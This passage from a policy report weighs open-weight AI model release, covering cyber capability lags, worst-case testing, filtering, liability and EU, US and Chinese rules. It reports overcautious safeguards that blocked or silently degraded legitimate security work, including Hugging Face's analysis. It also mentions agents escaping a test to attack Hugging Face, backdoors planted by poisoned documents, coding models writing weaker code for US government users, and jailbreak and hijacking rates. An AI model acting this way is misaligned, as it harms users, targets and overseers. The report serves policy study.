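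Succeeding once in ten attempts may be enough for an attacker if failed attempts have few consequences. If each attempt is independent, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. Failure is riskier in a real network than in the simulation, which has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Someone who fails 21 times in a company's network is likely to attract attention if anyone is watching it. The added harm should therefore fall mainly on organisations without security staff.

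Open models can also shorten the time that software makers have to protect their users. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks after the fixes became public but before users received them. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Software makers can defend against this fairly easily by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. Users depend on them to do this, since they can't install an update before it is released.

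Given this evidence, it is hard to argue that open models add almost nothing to the risk of cyberattack. But the evidence doesn't show how much they add, because none of these tests measures how many more attacks succeed in practice, which step 4 requires.

### How much warning defenders get

AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time. When a closed model gains a new hacking ability, defenders with access to the model can look for and fix the flaws it would exploit before an open model offers the same ability without safeguards.

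| Study | Open model | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Models released January to September 2025 | AISI's cyber evaluations | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Long attack simulations | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 short tasks | 5 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Open models in general | 291 tasks | 5.7 months |
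| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Index of cyber benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's short tasks each test a single skill, such as finding a flaw or working out what a program does, at levels from a novice with some technical background to an expert with ten years' experience. Each model got five attempts per task. AISI's headline estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag behind the frontier fits GLM-5.2 on both the short tasks and the long simulations. DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged by more than that on the simulations, where it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was already behind the frontier at the time. AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

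The Lyptus figure comes from The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus also estimates that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Because open models lag closed models by the same amount of time, they should manage tasks about half as long.

Epoch's estimate, which Barry published in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses a version of the ECI built from cybersecurity tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report the scores in *The Epoch Brief* and warn that some rest on only a few tests. GLM-5.3 scores 160, compared with 157 for GPT-5.4, from March, and 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Claude Mythos Preview, both from April. The leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, score 171.

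The two studies used different tests and counted the lag differently, so they don't establish that it shrank until July and then grew again. AISI counts from the open model's release, while Epoch appears to count back from October, at least a month after GLM-5.3 came out. It is clearer that no open model on Epoch's index had matched GPT-5.5 or Mythos Preview six months after those two models appeared. AISI had cautioned in July that its results, which compared open models with closed ones from February and earlier, couldn't be used to predict how quickly open models would repeat the large gains of April. The cyber lag has still been longer than the general one, which Raschka put at 93 days for the best open model in December.

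The lag between closed and open models protects an organisation only if it can prepare within that time. If it needs longer, attackers with an open model can exploit its weaknesses until it finishes. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems to safer cryptography in the first half of 2027. Suppose an open model could find the same weaknesses seven months after the companies disclosed them. Both companies would have finished by then, but an organisation that needed two years would be exposed for 17 months. The lag could also have started before the disclosure, since the companies haven't said exactly when they made their discoveries.

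### How small steps add up

The result of the marginal-risk test depends on which existing models count as "existing means". If a developer compares its new model only with the best open model already available, it will usually find a small increase in risk. But each release also raises the baseline for the next. If each one raises expected harm by 5%, and everyone regards 5% as acceptable, every release passes the test, yet expected harm more than doubles after 15 releases.

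A developer can avoid this by fixing the baseline at a certain date, or by setting an absolute limit on what a published model may be able to do. But a fixed baseline doesn't account for the fact that once a dangerous model is public, withholding another that is no more capable prevents very little harm. Developers should therefore report both a comparison with the latest open release, to judge the effect of a single decision, and a comparison with a fixed baseline, to judge where a series of decisions is leading.

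### Testing the worst case

OpenAI used both comparisons for its gpt-oss models in 2025. It delayed the release for further safety testing and then published the method in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Its researchers acted as a well-equipped adversary and trained versions of the model to be as capable as they could make them in biology and hacking. They did this because testing the model with its refusals in place would have revealed little about how it might behave after someone altered it. The trained versions still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the company's "High" danger threshold in both fields. They were at most slightly more capable in biology than other open models. OpenAI took these results as support for publishing the weights.

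The method is much better than testing only the finished product, but it can't set an upper limit on what outsiders will achieve. OpenAI ran the tests and set the threshold itself, and people keep finding better ways to use a model for years after its release. A developer will also underestimate the risk if it lets the model process too little text during testing. Lyptus found that GPT-5.3 Codex could manage hacking tasks of about three hours with a budget of two million tokens, and about ten and a half hours with ten million.

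Other developers have published much less. When DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, its documentation didn't mention any pre-release safety tests. Transformer wrote that the model was unlikely to be dangerous, but pointed out that somebody has to notice the first dangerous model before its weights are public.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtering added less than 1% to the training compute, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in other subjects. When they tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant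 text. That was more than ten times as much as models treated with earlier methods, which try to suppress knowledge after a model has learned it.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information they were given, for example through a search tool, so filtering protects best against people who couldn't find or understand that information themselves. The models were also less than a hundredth of the size of Ergo, and a much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the remaining data.

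Filters also make mistakes, letting some dangerous text through and removing some useful text. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the effect of these mistakes by steering what a model learns from dangerous text into a particular set of weights, which they then deleted. Restoring the deleted knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did with an earlier removal method. They, too, worked with small models. Özcan and colleagues describe other protections, including some meant to make weights harder to alter, but regard them all as early-stage.

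None of this transfers easily to hacking. A developer can leave out facts about particular pathogens without making the model worse at most jobs. But the skills needed to attack software are largely those needed to write and repair it, so an open model without them would lose many of its customers.

### Delays and limited access

A developer can sell access to a model before publishing its weights, as Moonshot does for commercial reasons. During that time, the developer can still monitor use and withdraw the model, and outsiders can test it. The institutes examined Kimi K3 in this interval, but a week leaves hardly any time to act on a bad result. A gap of several months would let software makers fix the flaws the model can find. However, customers who need the weights would have to wait, and some would choose a rival's model.

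Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system for models that exceed an agreed danger threshold but would be valuable to science. Developers would let only verified researchers download them, much as UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to medical data. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox without being able to copy its weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these tiers.

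Verified downloads failed to keep Meta's LLaMA from leaking. One dishonest or careless recipient is enough to leak a model's weights. If each of 200 recipients has a 1% chance of leaking them, the chance that at least one does is 87%. Sandboxes are therefore safer for the most dangerous models, provided they let researchers examine the model's internal calculations as well as its answers.

### How openness can make AI safer

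Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues for openness partly on safety grounds. Its signatories accept that developers lose control of published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability.

There is some evidence that open-weight models help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models in its defence. Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, complain that closed models' safeguards block legitimate security work, sometimes without telling the user. They object more to a model that quietly does the job badly than to one that openly refuses. They sell security testing, and in their own trial open models still found fewer flaws than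 the best closed ones. Closed developers could partly solve the problem by giving verified defenders less restricted models, but a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software may not qualify.

The signatories also point out that outsiders can examine open weights for hidden faults and develop better safeguards, and AISI says some of its safety research requires access to weights. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objected in a 2025 interview that the comparison with open-source software is weak, because nobody can read a model's weights as a programmer reads code. That is fair, but researchers can still learn things from the weights that they can't learn from a model's answers alone. A more serious problem is that finding a fault in an open model doesn't repair existing copies. Open-source software has the same problem, but people have more reason to install a repair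 that protects them than one that stops them from misusing a model.

A third argument is that a few closed models would become single points of failure, so one breach or hidden fault could affect a large part of the economy. Kapoor and colleagues likewise expect open models to produce more varied systems, because users can adapt them. This holds only if users adapt the models and choose different ones. If most users run the same popular model unchanged, they share its faults just as customers of a closed model do.

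Most of these benefits don't depend on publishing the most capable model immediately. Researchers can study safeguards on last year's weights, and a hospital can use them to check its network. A delay would, however, weaken defence against the newest attacks.

### Where the main parties disagree

NVIDIA's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* had 25 signatories at first, including Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face. By 3 August it had more than 270, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon but not Anthropic. The signatories oppose a ban on open weights and want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Many of them sell chips, hosting or products built on open models, so they have commercial reasons to sign. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists in July that "having more models is a good thing". Fortune (2026) took this as opposition to a ban on Chinese models, though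 he didn't say so directly.

Özcan and colleagues instead want developers to show that a release is safe enough before it happens, and warn that the absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't prove safety. Whether it is reasonable to wait for demonstrated harm depends on how bad the harm could be. If open models lead to more fraud, governments and companies can observe it and respond. Waiting makes little sense if a model could help someone build a biological weapon, because nobody could withdraw the model afterwards.

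Anthropic keeps its models closed and applies stricter safeguards as they become more capable. Amodei said in February 2025 that DeepSeek's model was the worst Anthropic had tested at withholding rare information relevant to biological weapons, but that he didn't think the models of that time were truly dangerous. Three months later, Anthropic judged that its own Claude Opus 4 might be truly dangerous. Özcan and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's updated R1, released with open weights the same month, outperformed Opus 4 on general benchmarks. This doesn't prove that R1 was equally dangerous, because general benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, but it shows that one company's caution achieves little when another publishes a comparable model.

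The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the greater danger at present is that the government will favour closed models and so harm innovation and liberty. It considers neither kind inherently better and cites the defence of Hugging Face, although it wrongly names Claude as the attacker. This is a strong argument against a general ban, which would also cover thousands of harmless models. But Cato doesn't address the main reason to treat the few most capable models differently, which is that developers can't recall weights after publishing them.

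In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) accepts that open models have no "kill switch" but argues that an American ban would leave the world with Chinese ones. He wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety. This would give developers a reason to build better safeguards, and other countries could copy the scheme. The plan depends on safeguards that people can't easily remove, and nobody has yet shown that such safeguards are possible for preventing the use of models in hacking.

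### Matching the release to the evidence

These disagreements narrow when the decision concerns a particular model and a particular threat. A developer could use the table to choose. The first column describes the capability of the strongest altered version that testers can produce, and the row depends on the field in which that version is most dangerous.

| Capability | Evidence needed | Release option |
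|---|---|---|
| Not yet tested | None available | Keep the weights closed until testing is complete |
| Little more than older open models offer, and well below an absolute danger limit | The developer's own worst-case tests, with published methods | Publish the weights |
| Clearly more than older open models offer, but targets can protect themselves within months | Outside tests, compared with both the latest open model and a fixed earlier date | Sell monitored access first and publish once defenders have had time to act |
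| Substantial help with serious attacks that take years to defend against | Outside tests with specialists, and proof that any filtering survives further training | Offer a sandbox, and publish only a version that lacks the ability |
| Credible help towards mass casualties for people without specialist training | A warning from specialist tests is enough, without proof of actual harm | Keep the weights closed and restrict access to the model itself |

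Judged on hacking alone, Kimi K3 belongs in the third row. It was clearly better at hacking than GLM-5.2, and a delay of a few months would have given the owners of small networks time to install updates and close unnecessary access. But the delay would have disadvantaged only Moonshot, and Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8 only about two weeks after Kimi K3's. If Qwen3.8 was similarly good at hacking, a delay by Moonshot would have given defenders about two extra weeks unless Alibaba had waited too.

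## Who answers for safety after the weights are public

A closed developer does safety work for all its customers. Once a model's weights are public, that work passes to the companies that host the model, the people who modify it and the businesses that build it into products. When someone runs a private copy, there may be nobody doing this work.

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it can act through a closed developer. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic disabled both models worldwide because it couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time. The order came in an unpublished letter, according to National Law Review's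 *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, after legitimate customers had lost access for 19 days. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2, also in June, and a similar order could not have shut that model down because users can run their own copies.

### Who can do what

| Task | Closed developer | Open-weight developer | Host | Modifier | Deployer |
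|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous abilities | Before and after release | Before release | Before offering the model | After each change | In its own product |
| Filter requests and answers | For all users | Only on its own service | For its customers | Can keep or remove built-in refusals | For its users |
| Watch for misuse | All use | Only on its own service | Its customers' use | Can't | Its users' use |
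| Suspend a user | Yes | Only on its own service | Yes | Can't | Yes |
| Correct a fault | For everyone at once | In a new version that others may ignore | In the version it serves | In its own version | By updating or changing the model |
| Withdraw the model | Yes | Can delete only its own files | From its own service | Can delete only its own files | From its product |

The table lists what each party can do, which is often more than the law requires. A host might never test the models it sells, and a modifier might not say what it changed.

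Closed developers also fail at these tasks, as OpenAI did when its agents attacked Hugging Face. When a filter covers every customer, its mistakes affect all of them. Hugging Face's staff asked frontier models for help analysing the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests, according to the Manhattan Institute, and the staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own servers.

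### One altered model, from developer to patient

Suppose a developer publishes a general-purpose model with sound safety training. Someone trains it further on medical conversations, removes its refusals to answer questions about doses, and uploads the result under a new name. A host adds this version to its catalogue, and a company builds it into an app about medicines. A woman doubles her dose after the app tells her it is safe, and she ends up in hospital.

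The developer could have tested beforehand how easily people can remove the refusals, but it could not see or stop the app. The modifier could have checked the model's advice on doses after training it, and could have published the name of the original model with a list of changes. The host could have required that information, run its own tests and removed the model after the first complaint.

The company was best placed to prevent the harm because only it knew that patients would ask this model about doses. It could have restricted the answers to approved leaflets, passed questions about doses to a pharmacist, or tested the app on cases with known answers. The woman could not have known that anyone had altered the model.

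The company is also the easiest party for her to find and sue. Under the EU's new product liability directive, which covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, software counts as a product and its manufacturer is liable for defects that cause injury. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but this exclusion doesn't protect a company that builds such software into a commercial product. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can also count as its manufacturer, so a business that does this could be liable too.

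The company might try to recover its losses from the host or the modifier. But permissive licences such as MIT disclaim all warranties, and the modifier may be anonymous. In the United States, the woman would have to rely mainly on state law on negligence and defective products. Courts have not settled how far those laws apply to the developer of a model that someone else altered.

When the user is the attacker, who can stop the misuse depends on where the model runs. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that someone breached several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026 with a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If the attacker used a host, the host could have noticed the activity and closed the account, but if the attacker ran the weights privately, only the targeted institutions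 could have stopped the attack once it had begun.

### What the EU requires of open developers

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, normally its developer, even if the provider is based outside the EU. It exempts providers of open-source models from some of these duties.

| Duty | Ordinary closed model | Ordinary open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
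|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documents for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adopt a policy on complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | No | No | Yes |

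To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that allows anyone to use, change and share the model. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 rule out licences that add restrictions above a certain number of users or require a separate commercial agreement for particular uses. Ergo would probably not qualify, because large hosts need Amazon's permission. The Act doesn't require developers to publish their full training data, so a model can qualify without meeting the Open Source Initiative's definition.

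The exemption makes sense for documentation because anyone can already inspect much of an open model, but it makes less sense for dangerous abilities because publishing the weights doesn't remove them. Lawmakers noted in the Act's preamble that safety measures may be harder to apply after an open release. The exemption therefore ends once a model has "systemic risk", meaning that its capabilities are among the most advanced and could cause large-scale harm.

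The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴, or 58% of the threshold, so the presumption doesn't apply. GPT-5, which is only slightly more capable, is far above the threshold. As training becomes more efficient, more models with the capabilities the threshold was meant to catch will fall below it. The Commission can still designate a smaller model on other grounds, such as its capabilities or its number of business users, and a provider above the threshold can contest the classification of its model.

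Whether Ergo reaches 10²⁵ operations depends on how many tokens Amazon trained it on. With 55 billion active weights, it would reach that total after about 30 trillion tokens.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original model, and its duties then cover only what it changed. For Kimi K2.5, a third is about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations. Adding more than 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations would push the total above 10²⁵ and bring the altered model under the presumption of systemic risk, even though the original was exempt.

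This rule works for a company that spends heavily on improving a model, but it misses a person who strips out the safeguards. The House committees put the cost of doing that to Zhipu's (Z.ai's) latest open model at a few thousand dollars. If a processor costs $3 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, $5,000 buys about 2.4 × 10²¹ operations, roughly 1/800 of the threshold for becoming a provider of an altered Kimi K2.5. Lowering the threshold enough to cover this person would also turn thousands of harmless hobbyists and small companies into providers. A rule based on the purpose or effect of a change would target the problem better, but regulators would find it harder to apply than a count of operations.

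A developer can't escape the rules entirely by forbidding use of its model in the EU. If the developer clearly forbids it but another company still builds the model into a product for the EU market, the guidelines treat the second company as the model's provider.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and order a provider to reduce a risk or take the model off the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that went on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, but Kimi K2.5 came out too late for that grace period.

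These powers work best against companies with EU customers, staff or assets. A Chinese lab that gives its weights away may have little in Europe for the Commission to seize. The lab doesn't need an EU representative for its ordinary open-source models, so the Commission may have no one in the EU to contact. The Commission could order a provider to withdraw a model, and European hosts would probably stop offering it, but copies on private machines would remain.

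### What Washington has done, and what it has only proposed

The United States has mostly controlled closed weights and left published ones alone. In January 2025 the Biden administration created an export control for some advanced closed models but excluded any model with public weights, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* recounts. A developer could therefore avoid the control by publishing its model's weights. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, said in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Trump administration wasn't enforcing that rule when it restricted Anthropic's models in June.

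After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, American officials debated whether to restrict Chinese open models. Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". In August, Rogin and Frankel's *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* found that most officials saw a threat but disagreed about what to do. Kyle Chan, now described as a Brookings Institution analyst, warned in Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* that a general ban could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech. He and Daniel Remler of CNAS thought the government would do better to discourage its contractors from using Chinese models and to publish what it learned about the models' risks.

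It is unclear whether weights count as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing system for weights should include free-speech protections whether or not they do. Including these protections would make sense even for a government confident of winning in court, because a ruling against a system without them could leave the government with no controls.

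Also in August, the administration reportedly exempted open-weight models from government testing. Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. The exemption seems backwards, because the government can order changes to a closed model after its release, while a warning about an open model is useful only before the weights come out.

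The measures in force against Chinese developers are narrower than the debate suggests. On 19 October, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026) announced a Homeland Security order that bans DeepSeek's technology from all federal civilian agencies' IT systems. The order doesn't cover private companies or other Chinese developers. Zhipu is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what Americans may export to it but leaves them free to use what it publishes. NVIDIA, for example, still offers Zhipu's GLM-5.3 Flash in its catalogue. An American company could still break export rules by sending controlled technical data to a service that Zhipu runs.

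Congress has considered bills that take different approaches. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reports that the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, drafted by Representative Bill Huizenga in April, would have the government identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly distil American models and consider blacklisting or sanctioning them. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, sponsored by Representative Gabe Evans, advanced in Congress on 1 September. *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that this bill would promote qualified open models and require regular public announcements about the risks of models from "foreign adversaries". Advancing does not make the bill law, which requires votes in both chambers and normally the president's signature.

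### The House report's proposals

The House committees' report of 20 November makes 12 recommendations. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* lists the main restrictions, which would prohibit Chinese models in federal systems and contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them. None of these proposals is law. The investigation didn't establish that the use of Chinese models at Airbnb, DoorDash or Anysphere had led to a cyberattack or a leak.

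The committees also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and components inside a product. This would address a gap, because an altered model's name may give no clue to its origin. In March, Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0, which had some government funding and was presented as Japan's largest model. People discovered from its configuration files that it was built on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. With a reliable list, the medicine company in the example would have known which base model it was using and could have acted when someone found a fault in it.

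A bill of materials depends on honest suppliers. The host and the company may unknowingly repeat an omission if the modifier leaves out the base model. Knowing a model's origin also doesn't establish whether it is safe. The Manhattan Institute cites research in which as few as 250 poisoned training documents planted a backdoor in a language model, though it notes that there is no public evidence of a state-planted backdoor in a Chinese one. A June 2026 Booz Allen test gives a stronger reason for caution. Three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when the prompt described the user as a US government worker. An agency with a bill of materials would know to run such a test, but somebody would still have to run it.

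In *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, Uren (2026) most favors a national open-weight initiative. It would give developers public computing power, shared testing facilities, customers in the federal government and lawful access to American frontier models for training. Uren expects OpenAI and Anthropic to lobby against this access, which would allow a form of distillation that their terms prohibit. An American alternative could give deployers a supplier within reach of American courts, but the supplier would not control the published copies.

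### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they will hold at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 in the Senate to 44. Bills not passed before the new Congress starts in January will lapse, and the two Republican chairmen behind the House report will lose control of their committees.

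Tighter chip controls have the best prospects. Both the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, support adding them to the annual defence bill. The controls under discussion include a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips or letting Chinese companies use them remotely.

A broad restriction on Chinese open models looks less likely. Ro Khanna, the leading Democrat on the Select Committee, told Rogin and Frankel that America has to lead on open-source AI. Democrats may focus more on the duties of developers in general. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to expand safety incident reporting and, as Lau and colleagues report, to override only state AI laws that are less strict. Such duties could cover American open developers, but a lab in Beijing would have little reason to report incidents to the US government.

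### China's rules

China regulates public AI services more closely than the release of weights. Its 2023 interim measures make a company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China responsible for the content the AI generates. If the service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The measures do not cover a lab that publishes weights without running such a service.

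China's government is preparing rules for open releases themselves. Homeland Security Newswire reports that the planning ministry has tied open-source sharing to compliance systems and that the standards body has begun drafting rules for how developers release and reuse open models. But Xi Jinping has encouraged open source without such conditions.

Export limits could matter more to users abroad. In July China's commerce ministry reportedly discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu restrictions on sending weights and training data overseas, according to Trivium China Podcast's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*. A proposal for new export controls followed in the autumn. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke interprets the proposal as a sign that Beijing wants to show it can stop the releases, though it isn't doing so now. If exports were blocked, foreign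 companies that kept using their existing copies would have to fix any faults themselves, without the developer's training data or code.

### What controls on exports and distillation can reach

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are one chokepoint, because a developer needs thousands of them to train its next model and a government can try to track physical goods. But chip controls can't weaken a model that is already public, and they don't apply to American developers.

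Controls on weights have to take effect before publication. American controls could require a developer in the United States to get a licence for an unusually dangerous model, but could not stop a Chinese developer from releasing a similar one. Just Security objects that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would end open access, discourage American innovation and do little about misuse within the United States. This objection is much stronger against a rule for all open models than against one that covers only the few that fail a serious safety test.

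Penalties for distillation would target developers that depend on American models or customers. They could deter a company like Moonshot, which hopes to earn money from American clouds. If distillation accounts for about half of how Chinese labs are catching up, stopping it might also delay dangerous abilities by some months. But a sanctioned developer could keep publishing weights, and Americans could keep using those already released unless the sanctions also covered use. Huizenga's bill relies on a 1977 emergency-powers law that exempts "informational materials", and whether published weights count is untested. Sanctions would also end the developer's commercial reason to cooperate with American safety testers.

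### What duties on hosts and modifiers can reach

Hosts can do more than anyone else about the safety of a published model, because they see requests and can suspend accounts. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which calls on governments to abandon export controls that fail to achieve their aims, also notes the importance of companies that provide access to models. A sensible duty would require hosts to verify large customers, record which base model they serve, investigate signs of serious attacks and act on warnings from government testers.

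Such a duty would work best for the largest models. Few people have the hardware to run Kimi K3, so most of its users need a host. The duty wouldn't apply to a small model run on a laptop, which needs no host. Attackers can also choose a foreign host that has no such duty, and they have more reason to do so than ordinary customers. A rule that covers 90% of a model's use might therefore cover a much smaller share of its misuse.

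Lawfare also mentions the idea of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Such a rule would make a careful American host of Qwen liable but not a careless host of an American model, although the danger depends on the model's abilities and how the host runs it. It could also push customers towards private copies that no host can monitor.

Liability for modifiers and deployers works only if the injured person can find them and collect the money. A party has a financial reason to take a precaution if

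c < q · Δp · H

where c is the cost of the precaution, Δp is how much it reduces the probability of harm, H is the size of the harm and q is the chance that the victim identifies the party and makes it pay in full. Suppose a $50,000 test would reduce the chance of a $20 million harm by one percentage point. The test is worth $200,000 to society. A well-known company with a q of 90% saves $180,000 in expected damages and will pay for the test. An anonymous modifier with a q of 5% saves only $10,000 and won't.

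Liability should fall mainly on companies that put a model in front of customers, because they are easy to find and can insure themselves. They can then demand tests and warranties from whoever hosts or modifies the model. The main objection is that a small company can't properly examine a model with a trillion weights, and might give up on open models. Protecting companies from some claims if they had run agreed tests would reduce this problem, provided that someone kept the tests up to date.

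### Trading antitrust protection for open releases

The leading American laboratories want protection from antitrust law so they can cooperate against security threats, including distillation. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting it on the condition that they publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation.

This would give deployers more choice, and perhaps safer models. In 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for American reference models. Agents built on DeepSeek were also 12 times as likely to be hijacked by an attacker. But OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as any of the DeepSeek models, so open weights aren't the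 cause of the weakness. An open model that better resists hijacking would be an improvement for a company whose agent reads emails from strangers, but it wouldn't protect anyone from a criminal who downloads the same weights and retrains them.

The releases would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese models, yet safe enough to publish and of little use to rivals. The Institute accepts that this leaves only a narrow range of suitable models. A release schedule would also put pressure on evaluators to pass models, because failing one would delay a release the laboratory had promised in return for legal protection. The agreement would need to let a laboratory keep that protection when a model genuinely fails its evaluation.

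It is also uncertain whether the laboratories would accept the proposed exchange. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already begun sharing information about distillation by April 2026 without it. They would give up sales in return for legal certainty about something they already do, and for any further cooperation that the law now discourages.

### Protecting people from copies already in circulation

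Duties on developers, hosts or known modifiers don't apply to an attacker with a private copy. Governments can still prosecute the attacker and help likely targets defend themselves. The House committees propose a dedicated channel for intelligence about AI threats, a role for the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, in coordinating incident reports, and an independent board to investigate serious cases.

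These measures work wherever the model came from, even if no one knows who altered it. Their weakness is that others usually get a warning only after the first victim has been attacked. After the first South Korean breach, for example, a fast report describing the tool and the flaw it exploited could have helped the next bank, but only if that bank had staff ready to act within days.
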